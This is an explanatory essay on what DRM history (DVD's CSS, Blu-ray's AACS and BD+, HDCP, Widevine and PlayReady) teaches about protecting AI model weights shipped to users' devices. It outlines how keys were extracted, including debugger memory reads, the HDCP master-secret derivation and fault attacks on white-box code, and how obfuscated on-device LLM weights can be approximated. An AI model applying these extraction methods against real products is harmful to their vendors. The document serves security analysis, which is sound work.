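# What software copy protection teaches about shipping AI model weights to users' devices

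## The problem of keeping a secret on a machine its owner controls

Publishers use copy protection to try to stop customers copying a program or film while still letting them run or watch it on their own machines. For films, music and books, it is usually called digital rights management (DRM). An AI developer faces the same problem when it ships a model to a phone, a laptop or a partner's server, instead of running it in its own data centre and sending back only the answers. The customer has to be able to use the model, but the developer would prefer them not to have a copy they can do what they like with.

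### What the customer receives

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, though RAND, an American research institute, uses the word for all the parameters learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the order in which the network applies them) can run the model, copy it and train it further. The file need not be large. Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights takes up about 8 GB at one byte per weight, according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a design for protecting language models on phones.

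Some developers encrypt that file in storage, but the processor needs the actual numbers to run the model, so they then sit unencrypted in memory, as Wang and colleagues point out. A video player can discard each frame after showing it. A typical language model uses its weights again for every word fragment it produces, so common software for running models keeps them in memory throughout, in large unbroken blocks that it reads in a predictable order, as *CloakLM* (2026) describes. Cryptographers have techniques with much stronger guarantees, but *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes them as orders of magnitude slower and rarely practical.

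Some schemes have the device work with disguised weights instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a group of these in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. The device's graphics chip receives, say, a weight matrix with its columns shuffled and rescaled, does the heavy multiplication, and passes the result to a small protected part of the processor, which reverses the shuffling and rescaling. Undoing the disguise has to take little computation, or the protected part might as well do the whole multiplication itself, but disguises that meet this requirement leave much of the original structure in place. By combining several disguised versions with the public model the developer had started from and a little task data, Zhou and colleagues built substitutes that performed about as well as the protected models, without needing the exact weights.

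### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why DRM strains it

The standard rule about what to keep secret comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*. The second of its six requirements for military ciphers is that a system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant secrecy of the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, not of the key. One of his reasons was that if too many officers carried a secret codebook, any engagement one of them fought in could compromise it. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security must lie in the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas adds that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a design should have few secrets and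 make them easy to replace.

Kerckhoffs rejected the argument that a cipher need only delay the enemy. Some authorities held that battlefield orders need only three or four hours of secrecy, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages must stay secret for much longer, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key.

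DRM satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle on paper, because its ciphers can be public while its keys are secret. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains the basic arrangement. The publisher encrypts the film and separately supplies a licence, which contains the film's key, encrypted under a key unique to the user, and some statements about what the user may do. The publisher trusts the player program to decrypt the film and obey those statements. But the program runs on the customer's machine, so it must be able to get the key there. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy would capture the cipher machine but not the key, whereas the DRM customer has the machine, the encrypted film and the key. The publisher can hide only where the key is and how the program uses it, which is the secrecy of the apparatus that Kerckhoffs told the army to give up.

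### The device-owner attacker

*Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes a remote adversary and a local one. The remote adversary is an eavesdropper between two parties who trust each other. This attacker may control every network link and can intercept, alter or forge messages, but has no access to the machines at either end. Good encryption protects against most of this. The local adversary is the end user, who has physical access to the device and can read or change any stored bit at any time. Encrypting the link doesn't protect against this attacker, because the end user is the intended recipient.

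Zhou and colleagues call this person the device-owner attacker. The older literature says "man-at-the-end", by analogy with cryptography's man-in-the-middle. Such attackers can run the protected program as often as they like in a debugger, which halts it at any instruction and displays its memory, or in an emulator, a simulated computer that records everything the program does. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, judges that current practical protections cannot completely prevent attacks, and that an attacker with enough time and resources always succeeds. Defenders therefore try to make the attack cost more than it brings in. This judgement covers only current practice, and what mathematicians can prove about hiding code remains open. Published claims that a new protection resists attack also deserve caution. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues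 (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, reviewed 571 papers and found only seven that both introduced a technique and tested the countermeasures an adversary might adopt.

How much an owner can see depends on which layer of the machine they can access. Root access is the administrator's ability to read and change anything the operating system manages. Phone makers normally withhold it, but determined owners often get it anyway. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which runs with full privileges and allots memory and processor time to all other programs. A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating system and can intercept the data that the operating system and its programs receive. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the operating system. TrustZone is the common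 example on phones with Arm chips. In remote attestation, hardware sends a distant server a signed statement of the machine's software state.

TEEs and attestation are promising because they rely on a part of the machine that the owner does not control, but their protection depends on what their designers assume. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory, which TrustZone does not encrypt, and side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from signals such as timing or power use. *C-FLAT* (2016), an attestation scheme for small embedded devices, also excludes physical attacks and describes this as a standard assumption for attestation protocols of its kind. The assumption is reasonable against malware that arrives over the internet, but much less reasonable against an adversary who has the device in hand and plenty of time to work on it.

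### Floppy disks and dongles

Software publishers faced this problem from around 1980, when cheap microcomputers created a mass market. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* describes the main protections they tried. Some publishers marked a sector of the hard disk as faulty and put a vital piece of the program there, so that ordinary copying tools would skip it and the copy would not run. Others required a master diskette with an odd format, or even with holes burned in it by a laser. Others used dongles, small devices that plugged into the computer. The simplest held a serial number, most answered a challenge from the program, and a few expensive ones did part of the program's computation. Hobbyists beat most of these schemes by going through the program with a debugger and removing every call to the protection routine. They did it for sport and raced to put the stripped versions online. Even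 paying customers often preferred those versions, since they were easier to back up and frequently more reliable. Publishers of mass-market business software mostly gave up on technical protection, while makers of expensive design software moved to licence servers on the customer's network. In Anderson's account, protection held when critical code was somewhere the user could not copy it, such as in a dongle, on a licence server or, nowadays, in the cloud. A model developer can do the same by keeping the weights, or some indispensable part of them, on its own machines, but then the model no longer runs wholly on the user's device.

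### One broken copy supplies everyone

The hobbyists matter more than their numbers suggest. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, explained why in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people pass copies to one another, from file-sharing networks to discs handed round a dormitory. (The word has since come to suggest hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

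- some fraction of users will get any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying;
- users will copy it if that is possible and interesting;
- fast connections link the users.

A protection system can therefore fail even if most customers could never break it. Once one expert breaks it and the unprotected copy enters the network, everyone else can download that copy without any skill. This is called "break once, copy everywhere".

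The more protected copies are in circulation, the harder it is for the defender to keep all of them secure. Suppose there are n copies, and each has a small, independent chance p of being cracked by its owner. The probability that all of them remain uncracked is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one is cracked is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Copies in circulation (n) | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
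|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

Making each copy ten times less likely to be broken lets a vendor ship only ten times as many copies at the same risk that at least one is broken. To keep that risk below 5% with a million copies shipped, each copy's chance of being broken would have to be about one in twenty million.

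These figures are an illustration and would make a poor forecast, because real copies run the same code and so tend to be either all secure or all vulnerable. The independent-chances formula overstates the danger if the design is sound, but a flaw in the design may be in every copy. Attackers also share their tools, and De Sutter observes that everyone can reuse a tool once someone has published it. Biddle and colleagues used the term "break once, break everywhere" for systems in which a method that works on one device works on the rest. A vendor can guard against that to some extent by making devices differ, but this doesn't help once a film or a set of weights has leaked from a single device.

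The engineers saw limits to their own argument. They wrote that even weak DRM is highly effective if copies circulate only within isolated groups of friends. File size also limited copying. Most users then had 56 kbit/s modems, on which an 8 GB weights file would have taken about thirteen days to download. At 100 Mbit/s it takes eleven minutes. The engineers also excluded military and industrial secrets from their argument because these are not typically widely distributed. The same is true of weights in a developer's data centre, until the developer puts them on a million phones. In one respect weights are more exposed than films, because a rival company that wants to study or retrain the model needs only one extracted copy and no darknet.

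### Secrecy, control of use, and delay

A developer that talks of "protecting the model" may mean any of three things. The developer may want secrecy, so that nobody obtains the weights. It may want control over use, so that the model runs only for paying customers, on approved devices, or for approved tasks. Or it may accept that one or both will eventually fail and want to delay that failure. The value of the delay then depends on what the developer earns or prevents in the meantime.

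Keeping a secret and controlling use are separate problems in practice. Basile and colleagues distinguish attackers who steal embedded keys or algorithms from those who bypass a licence check or run extra copies. Someone who deletes a licence check has defeated control of use without learning any secret. Biddle and colleagues thought that tying a program to one machine was easier than protecting a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while protecting a film also requires hiding secrets. They added that all the software copy protection deployed until then had been broken anyway. Secrecy doesn't provide control of use either, because a user who never sees the weights can still put the model, exactly as shipped, to any use it permits.

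Five questions make it possible to compare disc players, games, consoles and phone apps despite their different engineering. Is the secret a key, a piece of code, or the work itself? Where is it kept, and which layer of the machine must an attacker reach to read it? How long after release did the protection withstand serious attempts to break it? Does one break give the attacker a single copy, everything under the same key, or a method that works on every device? What can the vendor repair in products it has already sold? New keys, new code and revocation (shutting known compromised devices out of future releases) may restore protection for the next film or model, but they cannot recall a file that strangers have already copied.

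## DVD and Blu-ray: disc keys, revocation and renewal

The DVD, introduced in 1996, had a protection scheme that nobody could repair once it failed. Its successors, Blu-ray and HD DVD, used a scheme whose designers assumed someone would break it and built in a way to replace the keys afterwards.

### CSS and DeCSS

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted the film on a DVD. Each disc had its own disc key, which unlocked the film's keys, and each licensed maker of players had a player key. A disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of its disc key, one for each player key, so any licensed player, or anyone who learned a single player key, could open any disc.

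Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* treats CSS as an example of how to do copy protection badly. Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without protection, so the electronics industry designed CSS in a hurry and added it at the last minute. Its keys were 40 bits long, giving about a trillion possible values, to comply with American export rules. But the cipher was so weak that Anderson puts its effective key length at 16 bits, or about 65,000 values.

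The industry required companies that wrote player software for PCs to make their code hard to read. One of them, Xing Technology, left its player key exposed in its program, which came to light in 1999. The same year Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, which decrypted DVDs. Anderson thinks a tool like this was bound to appear, because the secrecy rules prevented a licensed player for the open-source operating system Linux, so its millions of users had to break CSS or go back to Windows.

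The studios had no good way to respond. They could leave the copy of the disc key meant for Xing's player off new discs, but then Xing's customers could not play them. This would not have helped for long, because the cipher was weak enough for cryptanalysts to work out other companies' player keys from the discs. Replacing the cipher would have meant replacing every player. The industry's lawyers got injunctions against people who put DeCSS online, but it spread further, including on T-shirts and in songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

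The studios still profited from DVDs. According to Anderson, Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales by 2008. He had predicted in 2001 that copying would stay limited for a while because sending a 4 GB film to a friend took hours, even on a fast home connection.

### How a player opens a Blu-ray disc

Blu-ray and HD DVD both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its licensing body, AACS LA (2019), publishes the design in *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements*. The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle and uses AES, a public standard cipher, with 128-bit keys. A player opens a disc in five steps.

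1. The player starts with a set of secret device keys, which AACS LA issued and the manufacturer installed. The set may be unique to that player or common to many.
2. It reads the media key block, a file on the disc containing many encrypted copies of one number, the media key.
3. It finds the copy meant for a group of players that includes itself, computes the key for that copy (the processing key) from its device keys, and decrypts the media key.
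4. It combines the media key with the volume ID to get the volume key. The volume ID is a number that the factory stores where a home recorder cannot write it, so a straight copy onto a blank disc will not play.
5. The volume key decrypts the title key, and the title key decrypts the film.

The further up this chain a leaked key sits, the more discs it opens.

| Leaked secret | What it opens | What AACS LA can do |
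|---|---|---|
| Volume key or title key | One film | Nothing for that film |
| Processing key | Every disc whose media key block uses it | Stop using it on later discs |
| Device keys | Every disc whose block does not exclude that player | Exclude the player from later discs |

### Excluding one player among billions

A disc player may never go online, so anything the industry wants to change after the sale has to arrive on a disc. The media key block must let every player that hasn't been revoked compute the media key, prevent revoked players from doing so, and fit on the disc. One option is to give each player its own key and put a copy of the media key on each disc for every player, encrypted with that player's key. But AACS numbers its players with 31 bits, which allows about two billion players, and at 16 bytes each, the copies would fill 34 GB of a disc that holds 50 GB at most. A single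 key for all players would require only one 16-byte copy, but AACS LA could never exclude an individual player.

Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), found a good compromise, the subset-difference method, and AACS adopted it. The method arranges the players as the leaves of a binary tree. With eight players, the tree looks like this:

```
                   1–8
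              /           \
          1–4               5–8
         /   \             /   \
      1–2     3–4       5–6     7–8
      / \     / \       / \     / \
     1   2   3   4     5   6   7   8
```

The licensing body picks a random secret for the top of the tree. A public one-way function turns the secret at any point into a separate secret for each of the two branches below and an encryption key for the point itself. Anyone who has a secret can compute every secret and key below that point but none above it.

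Each player receives the secrets of the points that branch off its own path from the top of the tree. From these it can compute the encryption key of every point in the tree except those on its path. For example, the path of player 3 runs through 1–8, 1–4, 3–4 and 3, so it receives the secrets of 5–8, 1–2 and 4.

To revoke player 3, the licensing body encrypts the media key once, under the encryption key of point 3. Player 4 already has the secret of point 3. Players 1 and 2 can compute it in one step from the secret of 3–4, and players 5 to 8 can compute it in two steps from the secret of 1–4. Only player 3 cannot get the media key. One 16-byte entry is therefore enough for the other seven players. A simpler method in the same paper, which gives each branch its own key, needs three entries (for 1–2, 4 and 5–8).

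To revoke both players 3 and 6, the block contains one entry for "players 1–4 except 3" and one for "players 5–8 except 6". This works because every branch of the tree also has its own independent set of secrets, which only the players in that branch receive. Entries for "everyone except 3" and "everyone except 6" would fail, because player 3 could open the second and player 6 the first. Some pairs need three entries. If players 1 and 3 are revoked, player 2, player 4 and the group 5–8 each need their own.

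In general, revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players exist. A block that excludes a thousand players needs at most 1,999 entries, or about 32 KB of encrypted keys. Naor and colleagues found an average of about 1.25r entries in simulations, and AACS LA gives 1.28r. In return, each of N players must store ½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1 secrets, which is 7 for the eight-player tree and 497 for a tree of two billion. Naor and colleagues calculated that the method could revoke up to 250,000 players on the DVD Audio format, which set aside 3 MB for this purpose, compared with about 10,000 for the method then in use.

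They also proved that revoked players cannot decrypt a new disc, even with all their secrets combined. The proof does not cover someone who extracts keys from a player that the licensing body has not revoked, as the attackers did in 2006 and 2007.

### The breaks of 2006 and 2007

AACS LA licensed software players for ordinary PCs as well as set-top boxes. A software player must keep its keys in memory while it runs, and the PC's owner can read that memory with a debugger. In December 2006, muslix64, a member of the Doom9 internet forum, began to recover the keys of individual discs this way. *More AACS Cracking* (2007), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls this process cumbersome, since each disc needed its own key.

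In February 2007 another member, arnezami, published a processing key that could decrypt every disc then on sale. A processing key still needs the disc's volume ID, but CDRinfo reported that at least one volume ID could be guessed because it was a rearrangement of the disc's production date. On 24 February Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported that a third member had found a device key, from which processing keys can be computed.

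One processing key could do so much damage because AACS LA had apparently used the same set of 512 on every existing disc. Each player could compute exactly one of them, according to *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) that also described the shared set. If AACS LA had used different sets on different discs, which CITP thought perfectly feasible, arnezami would have had to extract and publish many keys.

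The key became famous as "09 F9", after its first two bytes. AACS LA sent takedown notices to websites that printed it, and thousands of people responded by posting it elsewhere. Some put it in web addresses, and a commenter on the CITP blog pointed out that AACS LA then had to print the key in its own notices.

The technical repair took longer. AACS LA could have revoked the compromised software players at once, but their paying customers could not then have played new discs. Instead, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), the software companies issued free updates with new keys in April. They also had to restructure their programs, or the attackers could have found the new keys the same way. Studios reportedly held back some releases in the meantime. The licence also gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice before AACS LA could revoke their keys.

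The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. A few customers got them early and confirmed that the old keys did not work on them. On 17 May, five days before release, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its product to copy the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concludes that SlySoft had already extracted keys from a different player and kept them secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. By 31 May a processing key for the new discs was public, as HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) reported.

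The revocation mathematics worked as designed, but AACS responded more slowly than attackers did. If the licensing body takes R weeks to get a repair into the shops after each break, and attackers then take T weeks to break the repaired version, the newest discs are secure for T/(T + R) of the time. In April CITP guessed that attackers would need about three weeks. With R at 13 weeks, roughly the notice period, that gives 3/16, or 19%. SlySoft reduced T to zero by keeping a key in reserve, and a group with several players' keys could do the same repeatedly. AACS LA might have renegotiated the notice period, but CITP estimated that mastering and shipping discs would still take several weeks.

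In a 2007 post to a cryptography mailing list, *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, Ian G objected to models in which revenue stops when a crack appears, and gave the DVD as a counterexample. Disney's DVD sales support his objection, at least for films. Anderson blames broadband, rather than the failure of AACS, for the fate of the new discs as a distribution medium.

### Traitor tracing

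The licensing body cannot revoke a player until it knows which player leaked. The techniques for identifying it, which cryptographers call "traitor tracing", use either the pirate's keys or the pirated films.

To trace leaked keys, AACS LA can test the pirate's own software. It makes a disc that only half of all players can open and feeds it to the pirate program. If the program decrypts the disc, its keys come from that half, and the next disc splits that half again. Each disc halves the number of suspects, so 31 discs would be enough to identify one key set among two billion. Naor and colleagues designed their method so that this tracing needs no change to the revocation scheme and no advance limit on how many traitors have pooled their keys. If the search can't identify the traitor, it can still find a way to encrypt discs so that legitimate players can open them and the pirate program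 can't.

Tracing a pirated film to a player requires different players to show slightly different versions of it. AACS has a feature for this called sequence keys, which Allen (2007), on the same mailing list, describes as a watermark leading from decrypted content back to the player that produced it. Suppose a disc has ten scenes in two slightly different versions each, and every player can decrypt only one version of each scene. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so the versions in a pirated copy narrow the source to about one player in a thousand. Copies of later films narrow it further if the versions are assigned to players differently on each film.

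AACS LA made little use of any of this in the early months. CITP had found no discs with sequence keys. The processing key that arnezami published narrowed down its source, because only one in every 512 players could have computed it, but varying the keys from disc to disc would have narrowed it down much further.

Tracing also has limits that better management wouldn't remove. If every copy of a software player has the same device keys, as commenters on the CITP blog assumed, tracing can identify only the product, which many innocent people use. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Blacklisting, Oracles, and Traitor Tracing* considers an attacker who keeps the device keys private and publishes only title keys, each of which decrypts a single film. The licensing body then has no pirate program to test. Pay-TV companies sometimes traced customers instead. Anderson describes a cable station that advertised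 a free T-shirt but hid the phone number from legitimate viewers, so the callers were the pirates' customers.

### Renewable code: BD+

Blu-ray had a second layer, BD+, which let studios replace code as well as keys. Each licensed player contained a virtual machine, a small simulated computer, and the disc carried a program for it. The program could check the player for tampering. It could also repair parts of the film that the studio had deliberately corrupted, so a copier who decrypted the film without running the program got a damaged picture. If someone defeated one program, the studio could put a different one on its next disc, and the player's owner didn't have to install anything.

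The pay-TV industry used a similar trick in the 1990s, when pirates were cloning its smartcards within months of each new issue. New cards cost several dollars per subscriber, so operators didn't want to replace them more than once a year. As Anderson describes, they began to broadcast messages that the cards executed as code. The operators bought pirate cards, looked for calculations that gave different results on a clone and a genuine card, and made the descrambling key depend on the result. The clones then stopped working, and the operators didn't have to send subscribers new cards.

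BD+ did less well. The first protected discs went on sale in the autumn of 2007, and by March 2008 SlySoft's software could copy them. The studios issued new programs, and SlySoft issued updates in response. A disc's program has to run on the customer's equipment, so an attacker who builds an imitation of the virtual machine can run the program too and watch what it does. Pay-TV operators had an advantage over the studios, because a viewer whose cloned card stopped working missed that night's match even if the card was fixed a week later. Someone who couldn't yet copy a new Blu-ray disc could keep it and wait for a software update, because the disc would never change.

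### HDCP: keys that reveal the master secret

Revocation also works only if attackers who steal keys cannot make new ones. This assumption failed for High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that anyone with the keys of about 40 devices could compute the industry's master secret.

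Every HDCP device has a public list of 40 numbers, half ones and half zeros, and a private list of 40 large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public lists. Each device then adds up its own private numbers at the positions where the other's public list has a one. Both get the same total, which they use as their shared key. The totals match because the licensing authority computes every device's private list from its public list using the same secret 40-by-40 table.

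A table of two rows and two columns is enough to show the weakness. Let the master secret be

```
3  5
5  7
```

and let a device with public list (a, b) receive the private list (3a + 5b, 5a + 7b). The two fives must match, or the devices would not agree on a key. Device A has public list (1, 1), so its private list is (8, 12). Device B has public list (1, 2), so its private list is (13, 19). When they connect, A computes 8×1 + 12×2 = 32, and B computes 13×1 + 19×1 = 32.

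Suppose an attacker has extracted both private lists. Subtracting A's lists from B's gives the public list (0, 1) and the private list (5, 7), which is the second column of the master table. Subtracting these from A's lists gives (1, 0) and (3, 5), which is the first column. The attacker then has the whole table and can issue keys to devices that never existed. For example, the public list (2, 1) has the private list (11, 17). A device with this forged pair computes 11 + 17 = 28 when it connects to A, and A computes 8×2 + 12×1 = 28, so A accepts it.

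The real calculation has 40 unknown columns instead of two, but is otherwise the same. Crosby and colleagues estimated that it would take a few seconds on a desktop computer. The 40 public lists have to be different enough to determine the table. In their simulations, 40 random devices were enough 29.5% of the time and 50 devices 99.9% of the time. Devices give out their public lists freely, so an attacker can check whether they are different enough before extracting any private ones. An attacker might not need to extract the private lists at all, because the licence let a manufacturer buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

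HDCP had a revocation list for stolen keys, but the list could not stop someone who could make new ones. The designers had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates and had invented their own cryptography to fit. Crosby had suggested several fixes in an earlier note, including issuing no more than 39 public lists in total.

Five years after the flaw was published, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported that publication had apparently not changed the industry's plans. In September 2010 someone posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The nine years between the flaw's publication and the leak probably had little to do with HDCP's strength, because copiers could already take the compressed film straight from the disc, which was easier than capturing an enormous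 uncompressed stream from a cable.

### Only the next disc

Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* describes two limits of revocation. The authority must know which keys have leaked, and it can block them only on future discs. A player that AACS LA revoked in May 2007 could still open every disc pressed before then, and so could anyone with a copy of its keys. Revocation also has no effect on a film that someone has already decrypted, because the copy plays without keys.

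Studios could tolerate this because they always had other films to sell. Cracking this year's films doesn't give anyone access to next year's, so restoring protection before the next release preserves that release's full value.

A model developer could use the same system, encrypting each new version of its weights, giving every phone its own device keys, and including a block of data in each update that excludes phones known to have leaked. Streaming services also cut off compromised devices. If an attacker has found a key but not yet used it, changing keys quickly may protect the current version. But once the weights have leaked, sending honest users the same weights under a new key achieves nothing.

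The next version may also be only partly new. If version 2 is version 1 with a few months of extra training, anyone who has version 1 already has most of what the developer is trying to protect, and renewal protects only the improvement. The developer probably also has far fewer products than a film studio, where a leaked title key exposes one film out of hundreds. A leaked weights file may be the developer's only model of that size.

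Tracing could also work for model weights. The developer could change the weights in each customer's copy differently, by amounts too small to affect the answers, and later identify whose copy leaked. This would help it decide whom to sue or stop supplying. Tracing wouldn't undo the leak, and it would be less useful against attackers who compare several copies and obscure the differences.

Frequent model updates help only if the protection on each version takes a good part of the release cycle to break. Updates can make old copies less valuable. Pay-TV operators relied on old keys being worthless, and a company that copied a rival's assistant would find last year's version hard to sell. But each update goes to the same devices as the version that leaked, so if the extraction method still works, attackers get the new model too. Suppose a developer releases a version every 26 weeks. If attackers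 need three weeks to extract each one, they have the current version for 23 weeks out of 26, compared with six weeks if extraction takes 20.

The reply is much weaker if the developer's concern is misuse. An extracted model that could help someone write malicious software on the day it leaked can still do so after its developer releases a better one. The harm it can add falls if defences improve or if equally capable models become freely available, but a new release doesn't by itself bring about either change.

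## Streaming video: extracting keys from Widevine and PlayReady

AACS LA could repair Blu-ray's protection only by releasing fixes on new discs, but a streaming player has to contact the service before it can show a film, and the service can refuse. Google's Widevine, which runs on about five billion devices, and Microsoft's PlayReady handle most of these requests outside Apple's products. Researchers and pirates have broken both repeatedly, mostly in the versions that run as ordinary software.

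### How a film reaches the screen

*A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) describes the exchange as much the same in both systems.

1. The service encrypts the film, copies the encrypted file to servers near its viewers, and puts the content keys on a licence server.
2. The viewer's app downloads the encrypted film and passes an identifier from it to a decryption module, a piece of closed code in the browser, operating system or chip.
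3. The module writes a licence request, which includes the device's credential (a certificate with a matching private key), and the app sends the request to the licence server.
4. If the server accepts the request, it returns a licence. This contains the content key, encrypted so that only that device can open it, and conditions such as an expiry time.
5. The module recovers the content key, decrypts the film and passes the pictures on for display.

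A formal analysis by Delaune and colleagues (2024) describes the chain of keys that Widevine uses in step 5. The device's private key decrypts a session key. The module then derives another key from the session key, and this derived key decrypts the content key.

An attacker would most like to have the content key or the device's private key. A content key decrypts one film, usually for every user. Rafi and colleagues report that Patat and colleagues found most apps use the same content key for all users. They also cite a 2018 study which found that Amazon Music had encrypted its 40 million songs with a single key. Services probably share keys to save money, because they can then store one encrypted copy of a film for all customers instead of one for each. The device's private key is more useful to an attacker, who can use it to request licences from their own program and recover the content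 key of every film that the service licenses to them.

### Software and hardware levels

Widevine has three security levels. The resolutions below are typical limits on paid services in 2026, according to Fora Soft, a video software company.

| Level | Keys and decryption | Decoded video | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Inside a TEE | Protected hardware path | HD to 4K |
| L2 | Inside a TEE | Ordinary memory | Rarely used |
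| L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary memory | 480p to 1080p |

PlayReady's SL2000 corresponds roughly to Widevine's L3, and SL3000 to L1. Most phones and televisions support a hardware-backed level. On desktop computers, Widevine runs only at L3 in Chrome, Edge and Firefox.

Services restrict high resolution to the hardware levels because they expect someone to break the software ones. A 480p picture has about a twentieth of the pixels of a 4K picture, so a pirate who breaks L3 on a service that limits it to 480p gets a poor copy. This works only if the service encrypts each resolution under a different key, because otherwise the key in a 480p licence would also decrypt the 4K file.

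The restriction also has a downside for the service, because people with ordinary PCs are paying customers who want a good picture. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* reports that none of the streaming platforms the lab tested required hardware protection on Windows. If a user turned it off, the service supplied the film to the software version instead. Windows 10 still had a 69% market share in March 2024, and many of those machines lacked hardware protection.

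### Breaks of the software levels

In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3 after "a few evenings of work", as Android Police (2019) reported. Google had protected the key with white-box cryptography, cipher code written to keep its key hidden even from someone who can read and run it. Buchanan used a known attack called differential fault analysis, in which the attacker disturbs the calculation part-way through and works out the key by comparing the wrong results with the right one. With the key he could decrypt films using ordinary video software. He did not release usable code before Google had fixed the problem.

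The repair lasted less than two years. By October 2020 someone had broken the updated version and released a browser extension that decrypted films. The security firm Neodyme credits Tomer Hadad but notes a dispute over who was involved. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that it was improving its code protection again and that the weakness affected only L3, which services used for low-quality streams. Google also had most of the code removed from the code-sharing site GitHub.

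*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) describes an attack on L3 on Android. Google had obfuscated the code, but the keybox, the secret at the top of the chain, was unprotected in the device's memory, as the summary *Breaking Widevine L3 in Android* explains. An attacker who copied it could decrypt everything that services later sent to that device. The researchers reported the flaw to Google and Netflix and gave them the extracted keys so the companies could revoke them. The attack used an old, vulnerable phone that streaming services still supported.

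One line of attack on PlayReady started with television set-top boxes. In *Microsoft PlayReady security research* (2022), Security Explorations, a lab at the Polish company AG Security Research, describes how it used a fake device identity to get the keys to every film in the on-demand library of the pay-TV company CANAL+. The lab then spent about nine months on PlayReady's Windows software version, which Microsoft defends with obfuscation, white-box cryptography and restrictions on which programs may inspect the player. It announced the results in 2024.

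One of Security Explorations' attacks relied on a short period during playback when the content key sits in memory protected only by a simple mask. The mask uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If the key is 1011 and the mask is 0110, the masked key is 1101. Applying the mask again gives 1011, so anyone who knows the mask can recover the key. Among the builds it tested, Security Explorations found one mask in every Windows 10 build from August 2022 to April 2026, and another in every Windows 11 build up to March 2025. Someone who worked out the mask for either version could therefore use it for years on any machine running those builds.

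Another attack recovered the content key from the white-box code's data, which has to stay in memory while the film plays. Two more attacks extracted the private keys that make up the device's identity. With these keys, an attacker no longer needs the protected player and can decrypt licences that an ordinary web browser has received.

The lab's evidence is good, although it had a commercial interest in the research, which it wanted Microsoft to pay for. Each PlayReady licence is signed with a key that comes in the same encrypted package as the content key. The lab extracted these signing keys and recomputed the signatures on licences from Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, HBO Max and two other services. The results matched the original signatures. Amazon said it had no evidence of anyone misusing the technique against Prime Video.

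Microsoft also exposed internal PlayReady code itself in June 2024, when one of its engineers attached a 771 MB file containing the code to a public bug report. Security Explorations used the file to build a working PlayReady library with no obfuscation. Microsoft removed the post within 12 hours of hearing about it, but people could still download the file for another two weeks. Kerckhoffs objected to secret codebooks because too many officers carried them, and the same objection applies to source code.

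### Breaks of the hardware levels

TEEs are harder to break, but researchers have extracted keys from them too, because the programs they run have bugs. In 2016 Gal Beniamini extracted keys from Qualcomm's TEE, though these were for Android's disk encryption, not films. Rafi and colleagues report a later attack on Widevine L1 itself, also on a Qualcomm chip, by a researcher named Zhao. Zhao bypassed a defence that places code at random memory addresses and recovered the keybox from the TEE's protected storage.

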